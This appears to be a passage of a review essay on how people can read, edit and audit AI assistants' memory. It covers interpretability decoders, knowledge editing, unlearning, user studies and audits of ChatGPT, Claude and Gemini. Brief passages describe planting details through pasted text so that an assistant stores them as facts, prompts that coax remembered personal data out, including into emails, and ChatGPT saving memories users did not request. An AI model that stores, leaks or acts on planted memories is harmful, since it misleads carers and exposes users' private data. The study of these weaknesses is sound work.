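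A later study by Karny and colleagues showed people the chatbot's traits instead of how it represents them. The study extends *Neural Transparency* (2026), an earlier design by the same three researchers that helps people foresee how a chatbot's instructions will shape its behaviour. 246 people chatted for ten minutes with a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot and then rated it on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One group saw no scores, one saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and one saw a chart that changed after every message. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the model's internal scores for those traits. The charts reduced this error (d = −0.36, a small to moderate effect), and the changing chart did better than the fixed one (d = −0.32). The charts also reduced people's overconfidence in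 predicting the chatbot.

This study is larger and better controlled than the one on the dashboard, but the researchers marked participants' answers against the chatbot's scores, and the groups with charts could see those scores or an early version of them. The study therefore shows that ordinary users can read such a display, but not whether the scores describe the chatbot well. The scores did track the trait levels that the researchers asked for in the chatbot's instructions. In simulated chats with the standard assistant, however, messages written to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages written to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant did not become much more sycophantic or the score failed to reflect the change, and a user watching for flattery couldn't tell which.

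### Descriptions in plain language

Someone has to decide beforehand what sliders and charts will display. The decoder that Choi and colleagues trained avoids this by letting people ask questions in their own words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the underlying method in *LatentQA*, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) builds on it to train general-purpose models that explain another model's activations. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such oracles could recover secrets that had been trained into a model but never came up in its conversations.

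It is hard to know when to trust an activation oracle's reports. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model that saw only the original text, without any activations, could do as well as these methods on the existing tests. Suppose Carla mentions "my late husband" and an oracle reports that the model takes her for a widow. The oracle may have reconstructed her words from the activations and inferred this itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this problem as one reason oracles are difficult to evaluate. Oracles that have had further training can also have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

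In one informal trial, asking a model follow-up questions worked about as well for finding its errors as using an activation oracle. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong.

A partial remedy is to measure the oracle's confidence in its answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring it, using models trained to keep a secret word. If an auditor can list the possible answers, such as "stick", "frame" and "no aid", the most reliable method is to have the oracle score each one. If the oracle has to answer freely, the auditor can ask the same question 20 times and check how often the answers agree.

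Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach at Anthropic. One model turns an activation vector h into a short text, and a second model has to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which they measure as:

fraction explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (squared error of guessing the average vector)

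The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect copy. The texts often reveal what a model has assumed about its user, such as gender or occupation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the texts suggested that it had settled on Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

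The texts also contain many invented claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the general theme of a passage were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% of claims about details. A carer could give some credence to "this concerns an older person's mobility", but she needs the detail about the stick.

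The same post reports a more worrying experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers started one autoencoder from sensible descriptions and another from deliberately false ones. After training, only 7.6% of the first one's claims and 0.7% of the second one's were plausible, yet the two rebuilt the vectors almost equally well (0.70 and 0.68). A text can evidently carry the information needed to rebuild a vector without being true, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The exact percentages may not apply to Anthropic's much larger models, which do better on plausibility.

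### Changing a fact

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the texts. Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the text for that moment mentioned rabbits and carrots. The researchers changed these to mice and cheese, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed to match in about half the attempts, sometimes with odd results such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

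Steering of this kind, like the dashboard's sliders, works only while the system keeps applying it. A lasting change to what the model has learned requires new parameters. Meng and colleagues' method treats one table of parameters, W, as a store in which a vector k for the subject retrieves a vector v with information about it. The edit replaces W with a new table W′ such that

W′k = v_new

while disturbing what W returns for other subjects as little as possible. In this way they could move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model would then answer differently worded questions to match. Where a fact appears to sit turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit it, however, as Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

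*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) used 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. The editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently. Writing the new fact into the prompt worked best, which is a point in favour of keeping it as text.

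Even the direct success rates are lower under realistic conditions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. The methods also broke down within 1,000 successive edits. A year of conversation with Carla could easily produce that many changes.

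Some newer systems adjust their parameters during use to remember what they have just read. Zhoubian and colleagues list drift and instability among the risks. A simpler objection to storing Carla's remarks this way is that many people normally share one set of parameters, so an edit about Carla would either apply to everyone who uses the model or require a separate set for her.

### Erasing a fact

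Unlearning, or erasing knowledge from a model's parameters, began to attract wide attention with *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama 2 7B on versions of the Harry Potter books in which generic words replaced the distinctive ones. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the model mostly stopped producing material from the books, and its scores on common benchmarks hardly changed.

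A model may still contain information it no longer mentions. Deeb and Roger devised a good test of this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others. The model could not have worked out the other facts from the retraining, so any it recovered must still have been in the model. It recovered 88% of its original accuracy, which means the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

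This matters less to a carer, who is unlikely to retrain a model, than to someone with a legal right to have information removed. It is also a strong reason to keep personal facts out of the model's parameters.

### Learned vectors that return readable triples

A few designs try to combine learned memory with something people can read. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, present LatentGraphMem, in which one small model reads a document in pieces and extracts triples, up to a maximum of 150. It turns each triple i into a vector u_i. A second model turns the question into a vector q and scores every triple:

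score_i = qᵀ W u_i

Here W is another table of numbers learned in training. The answering model receives the 30 highest-scoring triples as text, which a person can also read.

In one example, the systems were asked which of two documentaries came out first. A-Mem, an explicit memory, found the date of only one. MemGen, which keeps its memory entirely as vectors, gave a wrong answer without showing what it was based on. LatentGraphMem retrieved both dates, 1993 and 2003, and answered correctly.

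| Answering model | Whole text, no memory | MemGen | Mem0 | LatentGraphMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.1% | 44.0% | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 50.7% | 49.6% | 15.9% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.7% | 54.6% | 17.7% | 63.3% |

These averages over three benchmarks favour the combined design, but Zhang and colleagues' claim that explicit memories collapse over long texts calls for some caution. The test passages average only about 1,400 tokens, far less than the histories in the conversation benchmarks. Searching the text for relevant passages scored between 7% and 16%, much worse than reading it all. That is strange for such short passages, especially since transcript search did well in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. The competing methods might have been poorly configured.

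The "implicit" memory is explicit by Zhoubian and colleagues' criterion, because each vector belongs to one triple and the store has its own means of retrieval. This should make the memory easier to control, since deleting a triple together with its vector should remove it from the search, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their training rewards only correct answers, so a triple may help the answering model without accurately representing the text. The triples also don't record the speaker, date or degree of certainty, which Carla's carer would need to settle a dispute.

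### Internal methods and an explicit record compared

| Operation | Parameters | Internal activity | Explicit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Researchers can trace some single facts; habits of reasoning are harder | Broad traits fairly well, details poorly | Anyone can open an entry, but extraction may have missed or distorted it |
| Changing | Edits often miss related facts and fail when they accumulate | Works for some traits, while the system keeps applying it | Easy to do; the agent may not act on it |
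| Erasing | Retraining brings most of the facts back | Ends with the session, unless the text returns to the model | Removes the entry; copies and inferences may remain |
| Provenance | No link to a source | At best, the message after which a score changed | Speaker and date, if the system stores them |

The largest difference is in provenance. As Liu and colleagues point out, training leaves no link between an output and the examples behind it, so users can't tell which ones influenced an answer. Internal activity is somewhat easier to trace, because it comes from text that someone can still read. In Karny and colleagues' interface, clicking on a past score takes the user to the message that preceded the change. But this shows only when a score changed, whereas an entry in Carla's record can show that it was Nina who disputed where they had lunch.

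Reading or steering activations also requires access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses open models or comes from the company that made the model. A carer who uses a commercial assistant can do neither unless the provider builds her a dashboard, but she can already read a list of dated notes if the assistant keeps one and lets her see it.

Internal methods can pick up assumptions that nobody stated, which no record can do. They could also help check whether an agent acts on its record. If the record shows that Carla uses a stick but a decoder indicates that the model is treating her as someone who walks unaided, the correction hasn't taken effect, and the carer could find that out before Carla gets the wrong advice. None of these experiments combined a record with a decoder, and doing so would require a decoder that is reliable about details like the stick.

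## Studies of people who see and edit an agent's memory

Carla's carer can correct the record only if she knows that the assistant keeps one, finds it and takes the time to read it. Many users of ordinary assistants don't get that far. For *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 Chinese participants from a university campus, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. The paper reports that 28 had no idea that memory was in use, but its next sentence calls the same 28 aware of it, so that number is unreliable. The other figures also suggest low awareness. Only five participants understood how long-term memory worked. ChatGPT can save a detail without being asked and then display a short notice, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) documents, but 30 of the 40 didn't know about such notices. Thirty-five had never opened the page that lists what the assistant has stored. Of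 the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything, so nobody corrected an entry.

Awareness may have improved since then. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 15 of 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could carry information between chats, and 12 knew about features such as Memory. Fourteen participants read their saved memories and found them mostly accurate, though some were out of date or came from a single unimportant chat. One was alarmed to find a date of birth and decided to delete it. Reading a record can therefore lead someone to change it, but these participants read theirs as part of a study.

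Even people who want an assistant to forget something often don't find the page that controls its memory. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 regular AI users a mock assistant with an ordinary memory page. The participants sent it a sensitive message, then imagined that they didn't want it to keep the information. Only three found the memory page on their own. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which can leave behind whatever a system has already extracted from it. Several weren't sure that their method had worked, and one checked by asking the assistant what it could still recall.

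### What people ask for

After Zhang and colleagues explained how memory works, all 40 participants wanted more control over it, mainly to add, edit or delete entries. Privacy was a motive for 35 and accuracy for only 14. Health information was among the things they most often wanted to delete. Carla's diary exists to record health information, and her carer's main concern is its accuracy, so these findings only partly apply to Carla.

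A later interview study with the same first author, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as one conversation, and others that their remarks went into the model's training data. Somebody with the first idea has no reason to look for an entry from last week. The participants had detailed wishes all the same:

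| Stage | What some participants wanted |
|---|---|
| Creating a memory | To decide what the assistant adds |
| Organising | A table of contents, or automatic sorting into categories or a tree |
| Using | To choose which memories apply to a task, and to see which ones the assistant used |
| Updating | To learn which memory a new one replaced, and to accept or refuse the change |
| Expiring | Deletion after a set time, and a division between recent and long-term memories |
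| Inferring | To see what the assistant has concluded about them and how sure it is, and to delete it |

A record like the diary agent's could support most of this, since it stores dates, sources and degrees of certainty. But one participant complained that ChatGPT doesn't reveal which memories it uses, yet had never opened the page for managing them after switching the feature on. Another wanted no memory at all, so that each task would be independent.

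People who talk to chatbots about their feelings also want to control which memories come up and when. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), several participants wanted to remove conversations with negative content, but another felt that a relationship without any negatives would be unrealistic. One participant suggested blocking a memory for a while and bringing it back later. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, users complained about memories that came up at the wrong moment. During one role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. The user needed a way to control when the companion brought up the fear, because the entry was apparently accurate and correcting it wouldn't have helped.

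### Editing the conversation itself

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), an early design, gave people nearly all of these controls. It turns each piece of a conversation into an object that the user can edit, delete or drag to a new position. The user can also hide an object, which turns grey and no longer reaches the model, or select several and have the model merge them into a summary, with the originals one click away. Dragging an object into another conversation shares it with a second agent. The screen shows exactly what the model receives, which Huang and colleagues describe as a form of common ground. If the carer hid Monday's remark about walking without a stick, she would know that the model no longer received it. Huang and colleagues left testing with users to future work.

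Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, tested a prototype in which the user describes a change in ordinary language and a language model rewrites the whole conversation to match, including its own earlier replies. Seventeen people, 15 of them technology professionals, used both the prototype and a standard chat for three tasks: correcting an old mistake, adding a constraint and removing a digression. They rated the rewritten conversations as cleaner and clearer, found corrections easier to make, and were less inclined to start again. They were also more confident that the chatbot would follow the change, though Barry and Hines didn't measure whether it did. All the differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated each person's three tasks as independent, which overstates the certainty.

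In Carla's case, this method would remove Monday's sentence, which might otherwise mislead the model, but it would also remove the evidence that she changed her account. To anyone reading the conversation on Friday, the assistant would appear to have had the information about the stick from the start. Barry and Hines acknowledge that an editable history makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The diary agent's graph avoids this problem by keeping both mentions.

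### Three kinds of record compared

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment by a different research group, with 132 people who had used AI coding tools, divided into three groups of 44. Each person built parts of two web applications with the same coding agent, in four sessions that took about two hours in total.

In the first group, the agent managed its own memory. Participants could read a summary of it and ask for changes in the chat. The second group shared a text file with the agent and could edit it directly. The third used MemoSync, which proposes new memories one at a time for the user to accept, edit or dismiss. Before each task, MemoSync lists the memories it plans to use and what for. The agent cites them while it works, and a separate check afterwards reports which ones the agent followed or violated.

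| | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Stored content matched what participants wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Participants knew what was stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Times they looked at the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times they approved or changed something | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |

In the last row, people who could edit a file at any time made less than one change on average in four sessions, while MemoSync's users made 25, partly because the system kept asking them to. The count therefore shows that people will review a record when the agent shows it to them, but not that they will seek it out. MemoSync's users rated the work as no more demanding than the other groups did, and the time they took didn't differ significantly.

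The reason the programs were better is less clear. MemoSync also makes extra calls to a language model to select relevant memories and check the result, and its users were already ahead in the first session, when there was little memory to review. To isolate the effect of visibility, an experiment would have to keep the memory the same and change only whether people can see it. *Observable Social Life Spaces* (2026) used this design with 24 people, but the visible content was the agent's own simulated daily life, not a record of anything the participants had said.

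The figures for what participants knew also need careful interpretation. A questionnaire listed the stored memories and asked how completely participants thought the agent remembered each one. The agent had stored everything on the list, so the right answer was always "completely", and someone who trusted the agent blindly would have scored 100%. Participants also had to judge whether the agent had saved each memory for one session, for the project or for all their work. When answers counted as correct only if both the content and this range were right, MemoSync's users scored 74.3% and the automatic group 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

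A record that people approve of does not necessarily help the agent more. The group with automatic memory scored lower on the tasks, even though its memory matched participants' wishes better than the shared file did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the automatic memory, which held at most 50 entries, lost technical details that the growing shared file preserved.

The match rests on participants' own judgement of what the agent should remember, which is reasonable for a programmer's preferences but less so for disputed facts. Some tutoring programs have an open learner model, which lets students inspect and challenge the program's estimate of what they know. A few test questions can settle a disagreement about that estimate, but no such test is available if Carla and Nina disagree about whether Carla climbed the stairs unaided.

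None of these experiments showed people a graph. MemoSync displays its memories as short texts in columns, with the option of viewing them as a file. Walker and colleagues' robot study compared triples with plain English, but a language model, not a person, read both. These experiments therefore didn't test whether Carla's carer would find errors faster in a diagram of linked nodes or in a list of dated sentences.

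### Who keeps the record in order

Before designing MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects. None maintained the agent's memory continuously, and ten typically checked it only when something had gone wrong. One opened an agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. All 12 said they wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before storing anything.

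When nine developers later used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, however, some found it asked for confirmation too often. Two wanted to skip confirmation for simple instructions, and a third thought the system should save a stated naming preference without asking. Approving every entry evidently appeals to people more in principle than in practice. A carer with several patients would tolerate it even less than a programmer with one project.

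An interface can reduce the work by drawing attention to the entries that matter most. *Ghost of the past* describes MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that Zhang and colleagues built after their interviews. After each message, it displays private details that a language model could infer from the user's past messages and memories. More sensitive details appear in a stronger red, and the colour is more solid when the model is more confident. Users can click on a detail to see the passages it came from, with the revealing words highlighted, and edit them there.

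Thirty-six people used three systems for five days each, on tasks about work, study or daily life: MemoAnalyzer, an imitation of ChatGPT's memory, and a version without memory. They made more revisions with MemoAnalyzer than with the imitation, and spent longer managing private information, an average of 30 seconds compared with 24. GPT-4o could infer 22% fewer private details from what they had left in MemoAnalyzer than from what they had left in the imitation, and 5% fewer than from the version without memory. The tasks were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told participants to disguise personal details. Still, the result agrees with MemoSync's finding that people edit a record when the system points to something specific.

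However, this measure counts every deletion of information as an improvement. Removing the entry about her stick would give Carla more privacy but make her diary worse.

Users can also set standing rules instead of deciding about each entry. Xu and colleagues collected 179 cases in which people had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories, such as health, money and family. The user chooses categories once in their prototype, FENCE, which then keeps any conversation that falls into one of them out of the memory.

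The 15 people who used the mock assistant with the ordinary memory page also tried it with FENCE. On five-point scales, their median rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5 for how well they understood the memory's behaviour and from 3 to 4 for how much they trusted it. Their rating of mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but this could be due to chance. Some said they no longer had to clean up afterwards, but the rules also gave them new things to set up and reconsider.

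Such rules are coarse. One participant pointed out that a single sensitive remark would make FENCE exclude a whole chat, which can contain months of unrelated material. Xu and colleagues note that someone may want health information kept out of memory in general but an allergy remembered. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the small model that applies the rules missed 18% of the category labels that human judges had assigned, and 32% of the labels it assigned were wrong. With health and family excluded, Carla's diary would be nearly empty. The opposite kind of rule might suit her carer better. For example, the agent could save everything without asking except changes to how Carla walks, which the carer would have to confirm.

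### Trust and evidence of use

A tidy, readable record could make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Several studies find that people trust an agent more when they can see what it remembers. Xu and colleagues report results of their own and cite a 2025 pilot by Yan, Fischer and Clos, in which people thought less of a chatbot when its memory was hidden and more of it when the memory was displayed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared an ordinary conversational agent that operates a computer with one that keeps an explicit record of its task, which people could pause and edit. Trust averaged 5.54 out of 7 with the record and 4.36 without it, and people also felt better able to stop and redirect the agent.

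More trust is welcome only if the agent deserves it. In an earlier experiment, Karny and colleagues showed people a picture of a chatbot's internal traits. This raised their trust in the chatbot but not their confidence that they could predict its unintended behaviour, so the extra trust didn't seem to come from understanding better what it would do. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners based their trust in ChatGPT's charts partly on how clear the charts looked. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each, but the beginners rarely checked them, even when they said they didn't fully trust the system. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people relied too much on a chatbot even when they could check its facts, and that how much they checked varied from person to person.

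People can also misplace their trust when the record is hidden. With the ordinary agent in *Task-State Governance*, participants were 70.8% confident on average but got everything right only 45% of the time. Some displays seem to make people's judgement more accurate. MemoSync's users estimated how far each memory had shaped the finished program, and a language model assessed the same thing from the code. The two differed by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.42 for the automatic group and 0.38 for those with the shared file. The agent applied most memories in all three groups, so a user who assumed it had applied them all would seldom have been far wrong. Still, the result fits Karny and colleagues' later study, in which charts that tracked a chatbot's traits reduced overconfidence.

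MemoSync's advantage here most likely came from showing what the agent was doing with each memory. People with the shared file could read all of it but couldn't see which lines mattered. During the week-long trial, one developer saw the agent cite an incorrect memory and stopped it at once. Another came back from writing a paper to find that the check had flagged a memory the agent hadn't followed, and said the error would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

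Six of the nine developers let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on. They may have had good reason to, or they may have become less watchful. The researchers didn't measure how many errors the developers missed, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

A list of correct entries therefore gives Carla's carer little reason to trust the advice, because the model may have ignored them. It would help if the assistant marked the entries it had used, provided the marks were supported by more than the assistant's own report. MemoSync labels each verdict as either the agent's own report or the result of a separate check. That check runs on the same language model, so deleting an entry and asking again is still the better test.

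### What people are willing to say

An agent with memory may learn more about people than one without it. In a small pilot for *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), people talked to a support agent for 30 sessions while the researchers switched its memory on or off every five sessions. The researchers tracked when each of eight personal attributes could first be correctly inferred. For every participant, more of these first inferences came in sessions with memory than in sessions without it. The pilot didn't vary whether people could see the memory.

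Seeing an agent's memory could lead people to share more with it or less. MemoAnalyzer's users left less private information behind once they saw what a model could infer from it. With FENCE, one participant felt "much safer" because the system would keep sensitive remarks out of memory. Neither study measured how much people shared with the agent over the following months.

In all these studies, people managed memories of their own conversations, but Carla's record also has other readers. Xu and colleagues cite research on shared chatbot accounts in which people deleted sensitive questions, used temporary chats or avoided private subjects because others might see their chats. If Carla knew that Nina and the carer could read every entry, she might likewise stop mentioning that she sometimes leaves the stick by the door, and the carer would then have nothing to correct.

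## Audits of memory in assistants people use

Most people in those studies used prototypes or mock assistants, and the researchers who built them could choose to show everything in an agent's memory. With ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company decides how much to show. If Carla used one of these, her carer could correct only what the company displays, and the assistant might use more than that.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users see

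OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of ChatGPT's memory. The older one keeps a list of saved memories, which users can delete one at a time. The newer one continually updates a broader summary of whatever seems relevant, using past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. On a page called the memory summary, users can type a correction or highlight a passage to correct. However, OpenAI says this page is a high-level view that doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers.

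ChatGPT can also list sources under a reply, such as a past chat, saved memory or email that contributed to it. These are a little like the provenance links in the diary agent's graph, since a carer could follow one back to Carla's own words. But OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped the reply. If Carla shares a conversation through a link, the shared version doesn't include the sources.

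Claude's memory consists of topics. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, a user can delete a topic or tell Claude how to change it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a separate setting for sensitive topics, with a notice each time Claude saves something about one. Claude never stores certain details, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

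The topics could be the stored memory itself, but they condense what the user said. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory* explains that the version of memory released to all users in March 2026 extracted details after each chat and kept them as a running summary. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude can also search past chats on paid plans, so even a complete list of topics would not cover everything it can use.

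Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported on 10 November that Google was introducing an equivalent for Gemini, a page that sorts what the assistant remembers into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove details and view a history of changes. Google officially offers the page only to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the United States.

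This page is also a summary, which Gemini generates from the information it has recorded, according to Ellis (2026) in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the summary gave this in English, so it doesn't reproduce the user's own words. A summary can leave things out, and a user has no complete list to compare it with, so they can't confirm Ellis's claim that the page shows exactly what Gemini knows.

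| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users see | A partial summary, or an older list of saved memories | A list of topics | A generated summary in categories |
| How they edit it | Type a correction or highlight a passage | Describe the change to a topic | Rewrite the text or describe the change |
| How they delete from it | Remove an item | Remove a topic | Remove a detail |
| What else the assistant can use | Past chats, files, connected apps | Past chats, on paid plans | Past chats, connected apps |

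OpenAI turns ChatGPT's newer memory off by default in its health care product and excludes it from the contract that covers patient data under US health-privacy law. It tells users not to enter patient data when the feature is on, so a US clinic could not use it for a diary like Carla's.

### What ChatGPT saved without being asked

Outside researchers can't normally look inside a company's memory store, but users can ask for a copy of their own data and share it with them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used this method, called data donation, with 80 ChatGPT users recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and obtained their chat history under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

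ChatGPT wrote to its memory with an internal tool called "bio". The exported files record each use, so the researchers could match each new memory to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants.

Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request, which the researchers identified by words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". ChatGPT saved memories from the other 96% without one. OpenAI's short help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* nevertheless describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Its longer page adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself.

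Saving things without a request causes more trouble in ChatGPT than in a diary agent, which is meant to do so, because many ChatGPT users don't expect it, as the interviews showed. The researchers found personal data, such as names or details of someone's finances, in 28% of the memories, and 7% contained data that the GDPR protects more strictly, most often about health. About a third of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

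Just over half the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. An entry about a user's fears is harder to check than one about where they live, and the user might not want a carer to read it, whether or not it is accurate.

The study found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, which is fairly reassuring. But more than 300 were not, and a grounded memory may be out of date. The figure also doesn't cover information ChatGPT should have saved but didn't. Failing to save such information was the main weakness of several research systems.

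The sample was limited to frequent users who were willing to donate their conversations, and only two of the 80 were 65 or older. The files record what ChatGPT wrote to memory, but not whether a memory affected later replies. The word search would also miss a request such as "keep in mind that I use a stick". However, lowering the share of unrequested memories from 96% to 80% would take more than 300 missed requests, which is hard to believe.

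*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study with a better search, got almost the same result. It analysed 179,057 donated conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that users had not asked for over 95% of the memories. The search looked for requests to remember something in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted misspelled phrases if they were at least 80% similar to one on its list. With a looser threshold, it wrongly counted questions such as "do you remember the news?"

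Zaman and Hoque were mainly interested in health, which came up in a personal way in 21% of the conversations. They found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. For example, if Carla said she felt dizzy on Tuesday morning, the memory might record that she has a balance disorder. Her carer needs to know that it happened on one morning and whether it has happened again. But only nine of the participants were 55 or older, so neither study shows much about what ChatGPT's memory records about people like Carla.

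Both studies also examined the older kind of memory, in which each addition leaves a separate trace. OpenAI's newer memory uses a background process, which the company calls "dreaming", to produce a summary from many conversations. Researchers may be unable to match a sentence in that summary with one message, and if so, they could no longer count requests this way.

### Planting personal details and asking for them back

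An export contains only what the company includes in it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) instead tested assistants from the outside. Using free accounts, they told ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika about two invented people, then tried to get the details back.

Each invented person had 83 attributes, including an age, a medical condition, an income and a favourite food. The researchers chose rare but plausible values, so that an assistant that gave the right value had probably remembered it rather than guessed. They planted the attributes in two ways. In the first, the person mentioned them in ordinary requests, such as help with an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the second, the person pasted in a note or message that contained the details along with a word such as "remember", then asked for help with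 the text.

The researchers next deleted the chats but left the assistant's memory in place. They looked for the attributes on the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each attribute by name. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether a reply contained the planted value, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 99% of a test sample.

The table shows how many of the 83 attributes turned up after the first kind of planting. The counts are calculated from percentages that Jarin and colleagues report.

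| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Question about each attribute | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

On average, asking about each attribute revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page did. ChatGPT's page showed only about half of the attributes revealed by any method. Claude's page did best, and Jarin and colleagues report no gap for it because the page and the questions each revealed 21 attributes. However, these were not the same 21. Claude revealed 26 attributes in all, so at least five were missing from its page.

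These missing details may not have come from a hidden part of the memory. ChatGPT still revealed some attributes after the researchers had deleted both the chats and the memory, so some of the details may have come from chats that it hadn't fully deleted. Either way, a carer can't see or correct the details.

The counts are also generous, because they include any attribute that came up even once in repeated tests. ChatGPT gave the planted value in only 35% of its replies to questions about specific attributes. A single denial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant doesn't remember a detail.

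Less direct questions revealed more details. When asked for one person's date of birth, Copilot replied that it did not have it, but gave it in response to a different kind of prompt. With its chat history intact, Replika never gave health details when asked directly, but always included them when a task required them. Asking an assistant what it remembers, as one participant in Xu and colleagues' study did after deleting something, is therefore an unreliable way to check that the information is gone.

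An assistant can also pass remembered details to other people. In a separate trial, the researchers gave Gemini access to email and used prompts meant to draw out what it remembered. It passed on the planted detail in 32% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes reached the recipient at least once. Carla's assistant could disclose the health information in her diary in the same way if it also wrote her letters.

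With the second kind of planting, four of the five assistants stored more. Copilot went from 33 attributes to 54, Claude from 26 to 39, and ChatGPT, which had already kept most of them, from 67 to 70. Suppose Nina pastes in a hospital leaflet that tells patients to remember their exercises, and asks the assistant only to shorten it. The assistant may save parts of the leaflet as facts about Carla, and without a record of the source, Carla's carer couldn't tell that Carla never said them. Anyone who can get text into a store can also tamper with what the store holds.

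Jarin and colleagues collected their data in June and July 2026, about four months before Google introduced Gemini's summary. Their finding that Gemini's memory page listed none of the 28 attributes is therefore out of date, but the study can't show how many the new page would list. The results for Claude may also be out of date, because Anthropic has since moved users to a new version of Claude's memory and let them export the old one until 9 September.

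ChatGPT's result shows that adding a page gives people little transparency if the operator shows them only part of the explicit store. A partial page can even mislead a carer, who may correct the one line she finds about the stick and think she has finished.

### What remains after deletion

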